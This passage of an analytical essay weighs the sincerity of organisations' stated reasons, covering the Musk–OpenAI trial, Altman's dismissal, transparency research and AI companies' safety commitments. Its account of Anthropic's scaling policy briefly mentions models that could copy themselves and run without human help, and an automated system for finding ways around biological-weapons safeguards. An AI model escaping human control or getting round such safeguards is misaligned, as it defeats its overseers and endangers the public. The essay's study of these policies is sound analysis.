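Two people who might have been expected to side against OpenAI also gave its account some support. The Next Web reports that Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director and the mother of four of Musk's children, did not corroborate his version of the founding commitments. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #16* that Altman is often less than candid, but that his account of the break with Musk is more accurate than Musk's.

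OpenAI therefore did need money, and people inside it believed so at the time. At least one founder, Brockman, also privately hoped to become very rich. The opportunity to profit was already public, because OpenAI had announced in 2019 that employees could share in the profits. None of these records shows what the founders would have done if the new structure had paid them nothing, so the two motives can't be separated.

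### What the Musk trial decided

The trial did not resolve this either. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims in about two hours. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jurors found he had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

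International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim. Any harm to Musk had to come after those dates, and the jurors found that it hadn't. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors therefore never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

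The jurors did not decide whether there was a theft, but both sides claimed more than the verdict established. OpenAI's lead lawyer said the jurors had seen the lawsuit as an after-the-fact contrivance. Musk said the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity, and promised to appeal. The documents and testimony that the lawsuit produced are far more useful than the verdict for working out OpenAI's motives.

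### The board's reason for dismissing Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Many people outside the company suspected the real reason was something else, such as a dangerous research breakthrough or a fight about how fast to release products. Altman returned as chief executive five days later, after almost all the staff threatened to leave.

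The records that came out later mostly support the board's stated reason. In October 2025 Sutskever, a former director who had voted for the dismissal, gave sworn testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He described a 52-page memo he had sent to the independent directors before the vote. He opened it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. So he had given the same reason in private, before the board had to justify the decision publicly.

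Helen Toner, another director who voted for the dismissal, gave examples in a 2024 interview. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her interview alone would be weak evidence, because she was defending a decision that had led to her losing her seat, but Sutskever wrote his memo before the decision drew any criticism.

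A law firm hired by the new board reached a similar conclusion about the motive. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board dismissed Altman after a loss of trust, and not over concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that his conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI had an interest in ruling out a safety scandal, and it published only the summary. But the firm and Sutskever approached the question from opposite sides of the dispute, and both described a breakdown of trust.

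Zilis's trial evidence adds a little. Field and Lopatto (2026) report that she was concerned about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company with no official product. Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion. Her concern bears on whether directors had grounds to worry about Altman, but having an investment is different from hiding it. Zilis had left the board months before Altman's dismissal, and after it she sent him a sympathetic message saying she had "no idea what's going on". Musk's lawyers also represented her, so her criticism of Altman deserves less weight than her failure to back up Musk.

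The records are better evidence that the board was sincere than that its accusation was true. Sutskever testified that much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of the incidents with the people involved. The directors may have honestly dismissed Altman for a lack of candour while relying on partly mistaken reports. One of Toner's complaints was about misleading information on safety, so the directors' loss of trust and their worries about safety probably overlapped. If the board had published two or three examples in 2023, outsiders could have judged the accusation without waiting for a lawsuit.

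### Why these cases give no base rate

In nearly all of these cases, the records came out because somebody suspected wrongdoing, and hardly anyone sues for the records of a decision that nobody doubts. Journalists went looking for Exxon's files, states sued the tobacco companies, and Musk sued OpenAI. The Business Roundtable study didn't depend on disclosure, but its authors chose the most celebrated corporate pledge they could find, and had already argued that such pledges were empty.

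Most published reasons could therefore be honest even if most of the disclosed cases are pretexts. Suppose 1,000 companies publish reasons for their decisions and 100 of the reasons are pretexts. If records come out in 20% of the pretext cases but only 1% of the honest ones, outsiders will see 20 pretexts and 9 honest reasons. Pretexts make up 69% of the cases they see but only 10% of all cases. Someone who knew the two disclosure rates could use Bayes' rule to work back from the 69% to the 10%, but nobody knows the actual rates.

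The disclosed cases are also biased in the other direction, because the most careful organisations leave few records. Sutskever sent his memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Managers who intend to deceive the public have at least as much reason to discuss their plans by telephone, and if they hide their reasons well, their pretext will never be among the disclosed cases. The disclosed cases could therefore overstate or understate the share of pretexts.

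Litigants also select evidence within a single case, quoting the worst lines from the other side's files and the best from their own, as both sides did with Brockman's journal and the early emails. Where possible, an outsider should read the whole document, or at least the sentences around a quotation, before giving the quotation much weight.

Even records leaked to damage an organisation can support what it said in public. In 2009 hackers stole more than a thousand emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia, and critics claimed the emails proved that the scientists had faked global warming. An independent review found no reason to doubt the scientists' "rigour and honesty", and their private messages showed that they believed what they had published. The same review criticised them for not being open enough. In one email the head of the research unit had said he would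 "hide behind" data protection law if people asked for his data, which undermined the scientists' public reasons for withholding it.

None of this weakens the evidence in a particular case. Exxon's 1988 memo reveals as much about Exxon as it would if somebody had picked it at random. But the selection matters when people use Exxon to estimate how often other companies are insincere. For that they would need records that come out whether or not anyone is suspicious, such as the transcripts some central banks release after a fixed delay.

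Uneven disclosure also affects comparisons between AI companies. Outsiders know far more about OpenAI's early private discussions than about those of its rivals, largely because one of its founders sued it. Brockman's journal justifies asking harder questions about OpenAI, but it does not suggest that the founders of other AI companies had purer motives, since most of their diaries, if they kept any, are still private.

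## Would publishing the deliberations settle the matter?

An AI company could publish the minutes of its meetings, so that outsiders wouldn't have to wait for a lawsuit or a leak. In 2009 the political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguished transparency in rationale, which means publishing the reasons for a decision and the facts behind them, from transparency in process, which means publishing the discussion that led to the decision.

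Mansbridge doubted that full openness is always best. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), she recommended openness "in procedures, information, reasons, and the facts on which the reasons are based". In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008), she argues that citizens can spend less effort monitoring a representative who already shares their goals and has a verifiable reputation for honesty and competence. That doesn't help much with an AI company, because the public doesn't choose its managers and outsiders are still trying to find out whether those managers share the public's goals.

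### Which kind of openness people accept

In *Open Procedures and public legitimacy*, De Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) describe an experiment that compared explaining decisions afterwards with opening the deliberations to view. Swedish upper secondary students read about a conference at which teachers, student representatives and the principal set rules on mobile phones in classrooms and on complaints against teachers. The story had five versions. In two, the conference met behind closed doors. It announced its decisions without explanation in one of these and explained them carefully afterwards in the other. In the remaining three versions, students could also watch by webcam. One of these included no extract from the discussion, another included an extract in which the representatives reasoned together, and the third included an extract in which they bargained and made threats.

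The students rated the unexplained decision as the least fair. They rated a closed meeting with reasons given afterwards about as fair as a webcam with no extract or a webcam that showed bargaining. Only the webcam that showed reasoned discussion was rated fairer than the closed meeting with reasons. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) therefore conclude in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* that decision-makers can gain considerable acceptance just by explaining themselves well afterwards.

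Other decisions produced different reactions. In a second experiment that de Fine Licht and Naurin describe, people read that a health service would stop funding IVF to pay for psychiatric care for adolescents. Those who learned nothing about who made the decision or how trusted the health service most. But *Wheeling and Dealing Behind Closed Doors*, a survey experiment in Germany, found that secrecy in negotiations reduced support for the resulting policy.

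These experiments measured whether people accepted a decision or trusted the people who made it, not whether they had learned the real reason for it. The school result even gives an organisation a motive to stage its meetings, because open meetings helped only when the audience saw reasoned discussion. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that a sceptic can dismiss reasons given afterwards as cheap talk, so the deliberations are more useful to a sceptic. But even a complete and honest transcript may not show one overall reason for the decision.

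### Three directors and one rule

Suppose an AI company has three directors and one rule, which is to withhold a model if it is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate. All three accept the rule and apply it correctly, but they read the evidence differently.

| Director | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Withhold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
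| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board votes two to one to release the model, although a majority thinks it is dangerous and a majority thinks the safeguards are inadequate. The company's press release could say that the model is safe or that the safeguards are adequate, but two of the three directors would disagree with either claim. An outsider who saw the votes on each question would think the company had broken its own rule, and might suspect a pretext, even though every director was sincere and consistent.

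The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed this problem in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit later called the general version the discursive dilemma. In 2002 he and Christian List proved that it isn't a quirk of majority voting. No method can guarantee consistent answers to a set of connected questions like these if it meets three conditions:

- It works for any consistent opinions the members might hold.
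- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles every question in the same way, looking only at the members' answers to that question.

List and Pettit's solution in *Group Agency* (2011) is to give up the last condition. The board can vote on the premises and let the rule supply the conclusion. It would then decide that the model is dangerous and the safeguards inadequate, and have to withhold the model. On their account, a group that works like this has its own reasons, which may differ from those of most of its members, and others can hold it to those reasons in later cases, as they can with any reason it publishes.

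Voting on the premises has drawbacks. Two of the three directors have to accept a decision they think is wrong. Director B, foreseeing the result, may also deny that the model is dangerous just to get it released, which would make the recorded vote on that premise insincere. The chair can also influence the outcome by choosing the procedure, calling for a single vote on release to get the model launched or for votes on the premises to get it withheld. A company could take that choice away from the chair by fixing the procedure in its safety framework before it has a model to vote on.

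The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle was more sceptical about group reasons. In "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" (1992), he argued that "legislative intent" is a contradiction in terms. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, and the winning bill may owe its success to the order of the votes. The same thing can happen on a board that has three options:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
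|---|---|---|---|
| A | Withhold | Limited release | Full release |
| B | Limited release | Full release | Withhold |
| C | Full release | Withhold | Limited release |

A majority of the board prefers withholding to a limited release, a limited release to a full one, and a full release to withholding. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option it saves for last will win. The minutes would accurately record the directors' arguments, but the outcome would depend on the order of the votes.

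Shepsle is right that a group's decision need not have a single motive, but that matters less for judging principle than it might seem. The test is what the organisation would have done in other circumstances, and an outsider who knows each director's reasons can often work this out. Suppose all three directors vote to withhold a dangerous model: A because of the danger, B because the company is short of chips, and C for fear of lawsuits. If the chips arrive, A and C still outvote B. If the model were harmless, C would have no lawsuit to fear, so A and C would vote to release it. The danger therefore made the difference, although only A cared about it for its own sake. But if the chips arrive and C comes to think that nobody could trace the harm back to the company, B and C will vote to release the dangerous model. The company's caution depends on both A's principle and C's fear of lawsuits,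 which no joint statement would reveal.

On courts with several judges, each judge signs the parts of an opinion they agree with, so outsiders know that two different majorities supported the two main steps of the Supreme Court's census ruling. A board could similarly publish short signed reasons from each director without releasing a transcript. Those reasons would be reliable only if each director accurately reported what moved them.

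### Do people know their own reasons?

Kant suspected that people can't be sure of their own motives, and experimental psychologists have found some support for this. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which 52 shoppers were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when the researchers asked for their reasons, and virtually all of them denied its influence when asked directly whether it could have affected them.

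Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory of why anyone would choose that way. As evidence, they cited cases in which outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. If executives do this too, "we were worried about safety" may be a sincere guess, based on what a responsible executive would have worried about.

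Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more startling version of the effect in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which of the two was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Some explained their choice by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that was missing from the photograph they had actually chosen. The researchers called this choice blindness. In a 2012 study, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people fill in a questionnaire about moral issues, then secretly reversed two of the statements they had rated. At least one reversal was accepted by 69% of participants, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

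Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1978 that an effect of this kind shows up only when researchers compare many people, so no single participant could have noticed it. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that the shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse. A shopper who did this and then said she had picked the best pair would be reporting her rule correctly, and position would matter only because it determined which pair she saw last.

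Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment in 2013, but an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had made some of their choices. Participants then detected 80% of the swaps involving those choices. So people may have more access to their reasons than they normally use, and careful questioning soon after a choice can help them use it.

These percentages don't apply to boardrooms, because an executive who has spent two months on a launch decision is unlikely to forget which way she voted. The stocking study is closer to the problem, because it concerns an influence that people don't notice or wouldn't think relevant. A manager who knows that the chips are running short may find alarming test results more convincing than she otherwise would. If she then honestly tells the board that the results persuaded her, the transcript will contain a sincere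 but incomplete reason.

Minutes have one advantage over later interviews. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report more reliably on what they are thinking during a task than on why they did something earlier. Minutes are closer to the first kind of report than a press interview a year later is, though people in meetings are also trying to persuade one another.

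### What happened when the Federal Reserve opened its transcripts

Public minutes can also change the meetings they record. The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve. In *How the Fed Makes Decisions*, Howes, Dordal I Carreras and colleagues (2025) observe that the Fed usually announces an interest-rate decision as if it spoke with one voice. The Federal Open Market Committee, which makes these decisions, has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at any one time.

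Fed staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and its members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the staff had been keeping typed transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

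Researchers could therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication. The economist Ellen Meade read the transcripts and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower interest rate. She found much more disagreement in the discussions than in the formal votes. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these records to test a model of committee members who care about their careers. They found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman once they knew the public would read the transcripts. An earlier version, Meade and Stasavage (2004), reports this effect for opinions on both the current interest rate and the committee's "bias", the direction in which it leaned for future decisions.

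*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) looks for benefits of transparency as well as costs. People who expect outsiders to judge their expertise have a reason to prepare better, but those who are unsure of their ability also have a reason to stay close to the group. Each meeting had two main parts, which let the researchers look for these effects separately. Members first gave their views of the economy, which they had spent weeks preparing. They then discussed interest rates, with Greenspan stating his position first and the others reacting to it.

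The researchers counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and used software that sorts text into topics. They focused on the 19 people who were on the committee when the news broke, and on the four years before and after it. Comparing the two periods isn't enough, because the economy changed and the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short remarks. So the researchers compared, within the same meetings, newer members with more experienced ones. Newer members had more to prove, so publication should have affected them more.

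| | Average change after October 1993 | Extra change for a member with 20 years' less experience |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited, economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Numbers cited, interest-rate discussion | +45% | +78% |
| Statements, interest-rate discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions, interest-rate discussion | −29% | −52% |

The percentages are relative to the average before the change. Members brought more data and took part in less back-and-forth, and both effects were stronger among newcomers. In the economic discussion, newcomers also covered a wider range of topics than experienced colleagues, which is consistent with better preparation. In the interest-rate discussion, they covered a narrower range, and their language was less typical of members who disagreed with Greenspan. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, these differences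 largely disappeared, so they probably weren't part of an older trend.

The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker than the evidence that they asked fewer questions. The finding on disagreement was no longer statistically significant when Hansen and colleagues sorted the text into 70 topics instead of 40, and they found no significant difference between newcomers and veterans when they used Meade's original record of disagreements.

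Hansen and colleagues also measured influence by checking whose topics other members later took up. After 1993, newcomers had more influence on other members, including Greenspan, so the researchers concluded that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. They did not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

A committee might reasonably accept that trade-off, but it is worse for an outsider looking for motives. Better preparation adds test results and forecasts, which a company could publish anyway. A director might spontaneously ask whether the company has the chips to launch at all, but questions fell sharply at the Fed, even with a five-year delay before publication. With that delay, an AI company would also have replaced a model long before anyone read why it had withheld it. A shorter delay would be more useful to outsiders but would probably make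 directors more guarded, and they would worry about lawsuits as well as their careers.

### Where the discussion goes instead

People who don't want to be candid in a public meeting can talk somewhere else. Greenspan used to visit the Fed's governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the governors, leaving Greenspan and the presidents of the regional Fed banks, and their main results became stronger. Private talks with the governors therefore don't explain those results, but an outsider reading the transcripts would still miss the talks.

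De Fine Licht and Naurin give European examples. After television cameras entered meetings of the EU's Council of Ministers, the ministers held much longer private lunches beforehand, and the European commissioner Margot Wallström joked that "we are gaining weight". Sweden has had a constitutional right to see official documents since the eighteenth century, and officials there have developed a habit of settling things orally. A commission that investigated Sweden's secret cooperation with NATO during the Cold War had to go to London for some of the most important documents because the Stockholm archives didn't have them.

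De Fine Licht and Naurin therefore ask who controls the release of information. An organisation can edit what it knows it will have to publish, but not what a whistleblower or reporter finds without warning. They cite a study, which Naurin co-wrote, showing that a free press reduces corruption more than disclosure rules that governments carry out themselves. By the same reasoning, minutes that a company writes for publication are weaker evidence of its motives than emails exposed by litigation.

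The Bank of England's interest-rate committee has tried to protect candid discussion by having members debate freely on one day and read prepared statements for the record on another. In a 2014 review, Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, recommended that the Bank publish transcripts of only the later session, after eight years. In *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*, Hays interviewed Meade, who expects Warsh to seek more open debate at Fed meetings too. A private session may well improve the decision, but it leaves outsiders with only the prepared statements, which are closer to transparency in rationale than to a record of how members reached their views.

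### What minutes can still show

Minutes are more useful for establishing what happened in a meeting than for establishing what was in anyone's mind. Suppose the hypothetical company publishes the minutes of the meetings at which it decided to withhold its dangerous model, leaving out the details of its safeguards and its computing costs. (An assessor with confidential access could read those parts.)

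The dates would show whether the board saw the test results before it decided. They are fairly hard to fake, since the testers, the directors and whoever took the minutes would all have to give the same false account. The minutes would show which options the board considered. If it discussed only whether to launch in March or wait for the next delivery of chips, danger was probably not its main concern.

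Objections deserve the most attention, particularly the ones that embarrass the company. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 20% of expedient companies and 2% of principled ones would publish minutes in which the head of safety objects to a launch and the chief executive overrules her to meet a sales target. Finding such an exchange would lower an outsider's belief that the company is principled from 50% to 9%. Not finding one would raise it only to 55%, because most expedient companies would have kept it out of the minutes or never had the argument in the meeting.

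An objection can also count in the company's favour. The head of sales might tell the board that withholding the model for six months will cost $100 million and lose two named customers to a rival, and the chief executive might overrule him because the safeguards aren't ready. A company could stage that exchange too, but the sales figures, the customers and the rival's contracts all exist outside the minutes, so somebody could use them to check whether his objection had merit.

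## Have AI companies kept to the principles they published?

AI companies rarely publish minutes, but many publish rules that outsiders can compare with what the company did next. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and label AI-generated images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

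In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House's wording of the commitments. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

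The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model and let anyone who steals them run it. They averaged 17% on this commitment, and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, because none of the other five companies scored more than two-thirds.) They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34%.

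### What a score of zero means

A company scores zero on an indicator if it broke the commitment, but also if it kept the commitment and didn't disclose this. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. Anthropic was the only company to disclose a programme for detecting employees who might steal its models. If seven of the other fifteen companies ran such a programme without disclosing it, they would have kept their word and the remaining eight would have broken it, but all fifteen would still score zero. Companies have some excuse for silence about security, since describing their defences can help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company disclosed something on every security indicator.

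A company could also earn a point without complying, because the evidence came from the companies themselves. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images because they don't make audio or image models.

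The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which they had commercial reasons to do anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The researchers suspect this is because the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such a commitment, partly to clarify what they did differently because of it. Such a report would be much more useful than a higher score for judging whether a company acted on principle.

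The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter controls on AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades companies' safety practices, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+. The experts judge how good the practices are rather than whether companies kept to their published principles, so a company that promised very little and did all of it could still get a low grade.

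### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a better test of principle than the White House list, because it was specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach and demanding enough to tempt the company into one. Anthropic (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed its models at the time on the second level. A model would reach the third if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

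Anthropic had to introduce security measures before training a model at each level, and further safeguards before releasing one. It promised to pause training or delay the release if a model reached a level before the required measures were in place. It also promised to test for the next level every three months, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Two other passages in the 2023 text matter for judging what came later. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. It also allowed for "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe with AI. It would loosen them only in consultation with governments, and would publish its case for doing so as far as possible.

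In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic described the promise to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect" and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Anthropic had put this more mildly in its original announcement, writing that the system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause if safety procedures fall behind.

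Before version 3.0 Anthropic revised the policy three times, and each revision loosened at least one requirement:

- **October 2024.** Anthropic widened the emergency exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain that it could now lower its safeguards if a rival passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would also have to press the US government to act. In the same revision it extended the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) discloses on its policy page that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and says the longer interval avoids rushed work.
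- **March 2025.** Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records this, but the summary on the company's website mentions only the commitment that replaced it.
- **May 2025.** Anthropic decided that third-level security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later it activated the third-level safeguards for the first time.

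Anthropic defended the May change by arguing that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That may be correct, but Anthropic could have said so months earlier. Waiting until the week before the standard took effect makes it look as if the company was adjusting the standard to fit what it had built.

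The policy did make a difference. Anthropic activated the third-level safeguards, which included software that blocks requests related to biological weapons, when it could no longer rule out that its new model was dangerous enough to need them, although it had not established that it was. An expedient company could have used the same uncertainty as a reason to wait.

### What version 3.0 took out and put in

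Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which omits both that commitment and the general promise to pause.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do. It moved stronger security, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, to its recommendations for the industry. Williams and Freund noticed some less prominent removals. Anthropic dropped its promise to write a detailed case for the safety of any model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher,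 and it removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explanation.

In return, Anthropic took on several new obligations:

- It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It has to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and to admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous.
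- It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" and grades itself on.
- If it goes ahead largely because rivals' models pose the same risk anyway, its board must approve the Risk Report. So must the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in how Anthropic is run.
- It must get an outside review when a report covers a model able to double the pace of AI progress and the public version omits important information.

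The Roadmap has had some effect. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had met two of the Roadmap's goals. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met another in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. The target was for the system to do at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such weaknesses, and Anthropic made that comparison itself.

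### The reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could neither show that the risk was low nor convince anyone that it was high. Second, governments had lost interest in safety rules. Third, the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Here it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest standard of security for model weights is "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

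In the policy itself, Anthropic relied on a fourth argument, about collective action. It argued that if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, that developer loses its ability to do safety research and careless developers set the pace of development.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, put more weight on flaws in the original design. He had helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and now thought that promising to pause unilaterally had never been wise. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous pause. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He didn't think the pressure had led the company to make any unreasonable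 judgments.

Anthropic's admission that its safety tests had been under commercial pressure is the most credible of the published reasons if we ask, as Farrell and Rabin do, why a speaker would want listeners to believe something. A company that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to volunteer this. But the admission also gives outsiders a reason to trust those tests less, including the ones Anthropic ran just before it changed the policy.

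Karnofsky also said that dwindling hopes of regulation had not prompted the change, because they were not new, whereas the company's announcement gave politics a larger role. The two explanations suggest that people at Anthropic supported the new policy for different reasons. Because both appeared on the same day, they aren't the kind of shifting explanations that make judges suspicious. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, emphasised competition, telling TIME that Anthropic couldn't make promises on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

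Each of these reasons also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, because a pause would have meant losing customers and revenue. The collective action argument even depends on that loss. So the revision is a case of mixed motives, and the published reasons can't show whether Anthropic would have dropped the promise if keeping it had put little business at risk.

### A broken promise?

Gallagher writes about work by the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She calls the old policy the strongest safety commitment any frontier AI company had made, and sees what happened to it as evidence that companies cannot be left to write their own rules. She quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

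Anthropic's defenders can reply that the policy always provided for revision and that, from October 2024, it had an exception that applied if rivals were reckless. Williams and Freund accept this, but note that the exception was in a footnote and that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding. Anthropic had called the promise to pause the policy's most notable aspect, so it can't expect readers to take that promise less seriously because of a footnote.

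There is little to suggest that Anthropic was giving in to Pete Hegseth when it released version 3.0, although the release came on the day he threatened to compel the company to supply Claude to the Pentagon. This policy didn't contain the limits on military use that the Pentagon objected to, and two days later Anthropic refused to drop those limits. Karnofsky had also been pressing for the rewrite since February 2025. Competition is a much more plausible motive, and Anthropic put it at the centre of its explanation.

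Williams and Freund, who were not writing on the Centre's behalf, began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and that Anthropic would be judging its own performance. But they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They considered an honest statement of what it would do better than a promise it would break or escape by arguing that its model added little to the danger from everyone else's.

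Their argument is a good reason to prefer version 3.0 to a sham, but Anthropic still made a promise in 2023 that it later found too burdensome to keep. The revision alone is only moderate evidence that the company is expedient, because a principled company might also have found the collective action argument persuasive. If 50% of principled companies and 90% of expedient ones would have dropped the promise in Anthropic's position, someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the company was principled should lower that estimate to about 36%.

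Gallagher also criticises how Anthropic complied with California's Senate Bill 53. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it, so the detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the most important risks and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. Whatever the motive, the arrangement left the company free to drop the pause without changing the document that the law requires it to follow.

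### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI had already given itself a similar way out in April 2025, when it added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause is more demanding than Anthropic's new policy in one respect, because it applies only after a rival has released a system, which outsiders can check, whereas Anthropic dropped its promise because of what it expected rivals to do.

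The Midas Project accuses OpenAI, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of breaking rules that were still in force, which is more serious than changing them. Its accusations and the companies' replies below come from Gallagher's account.

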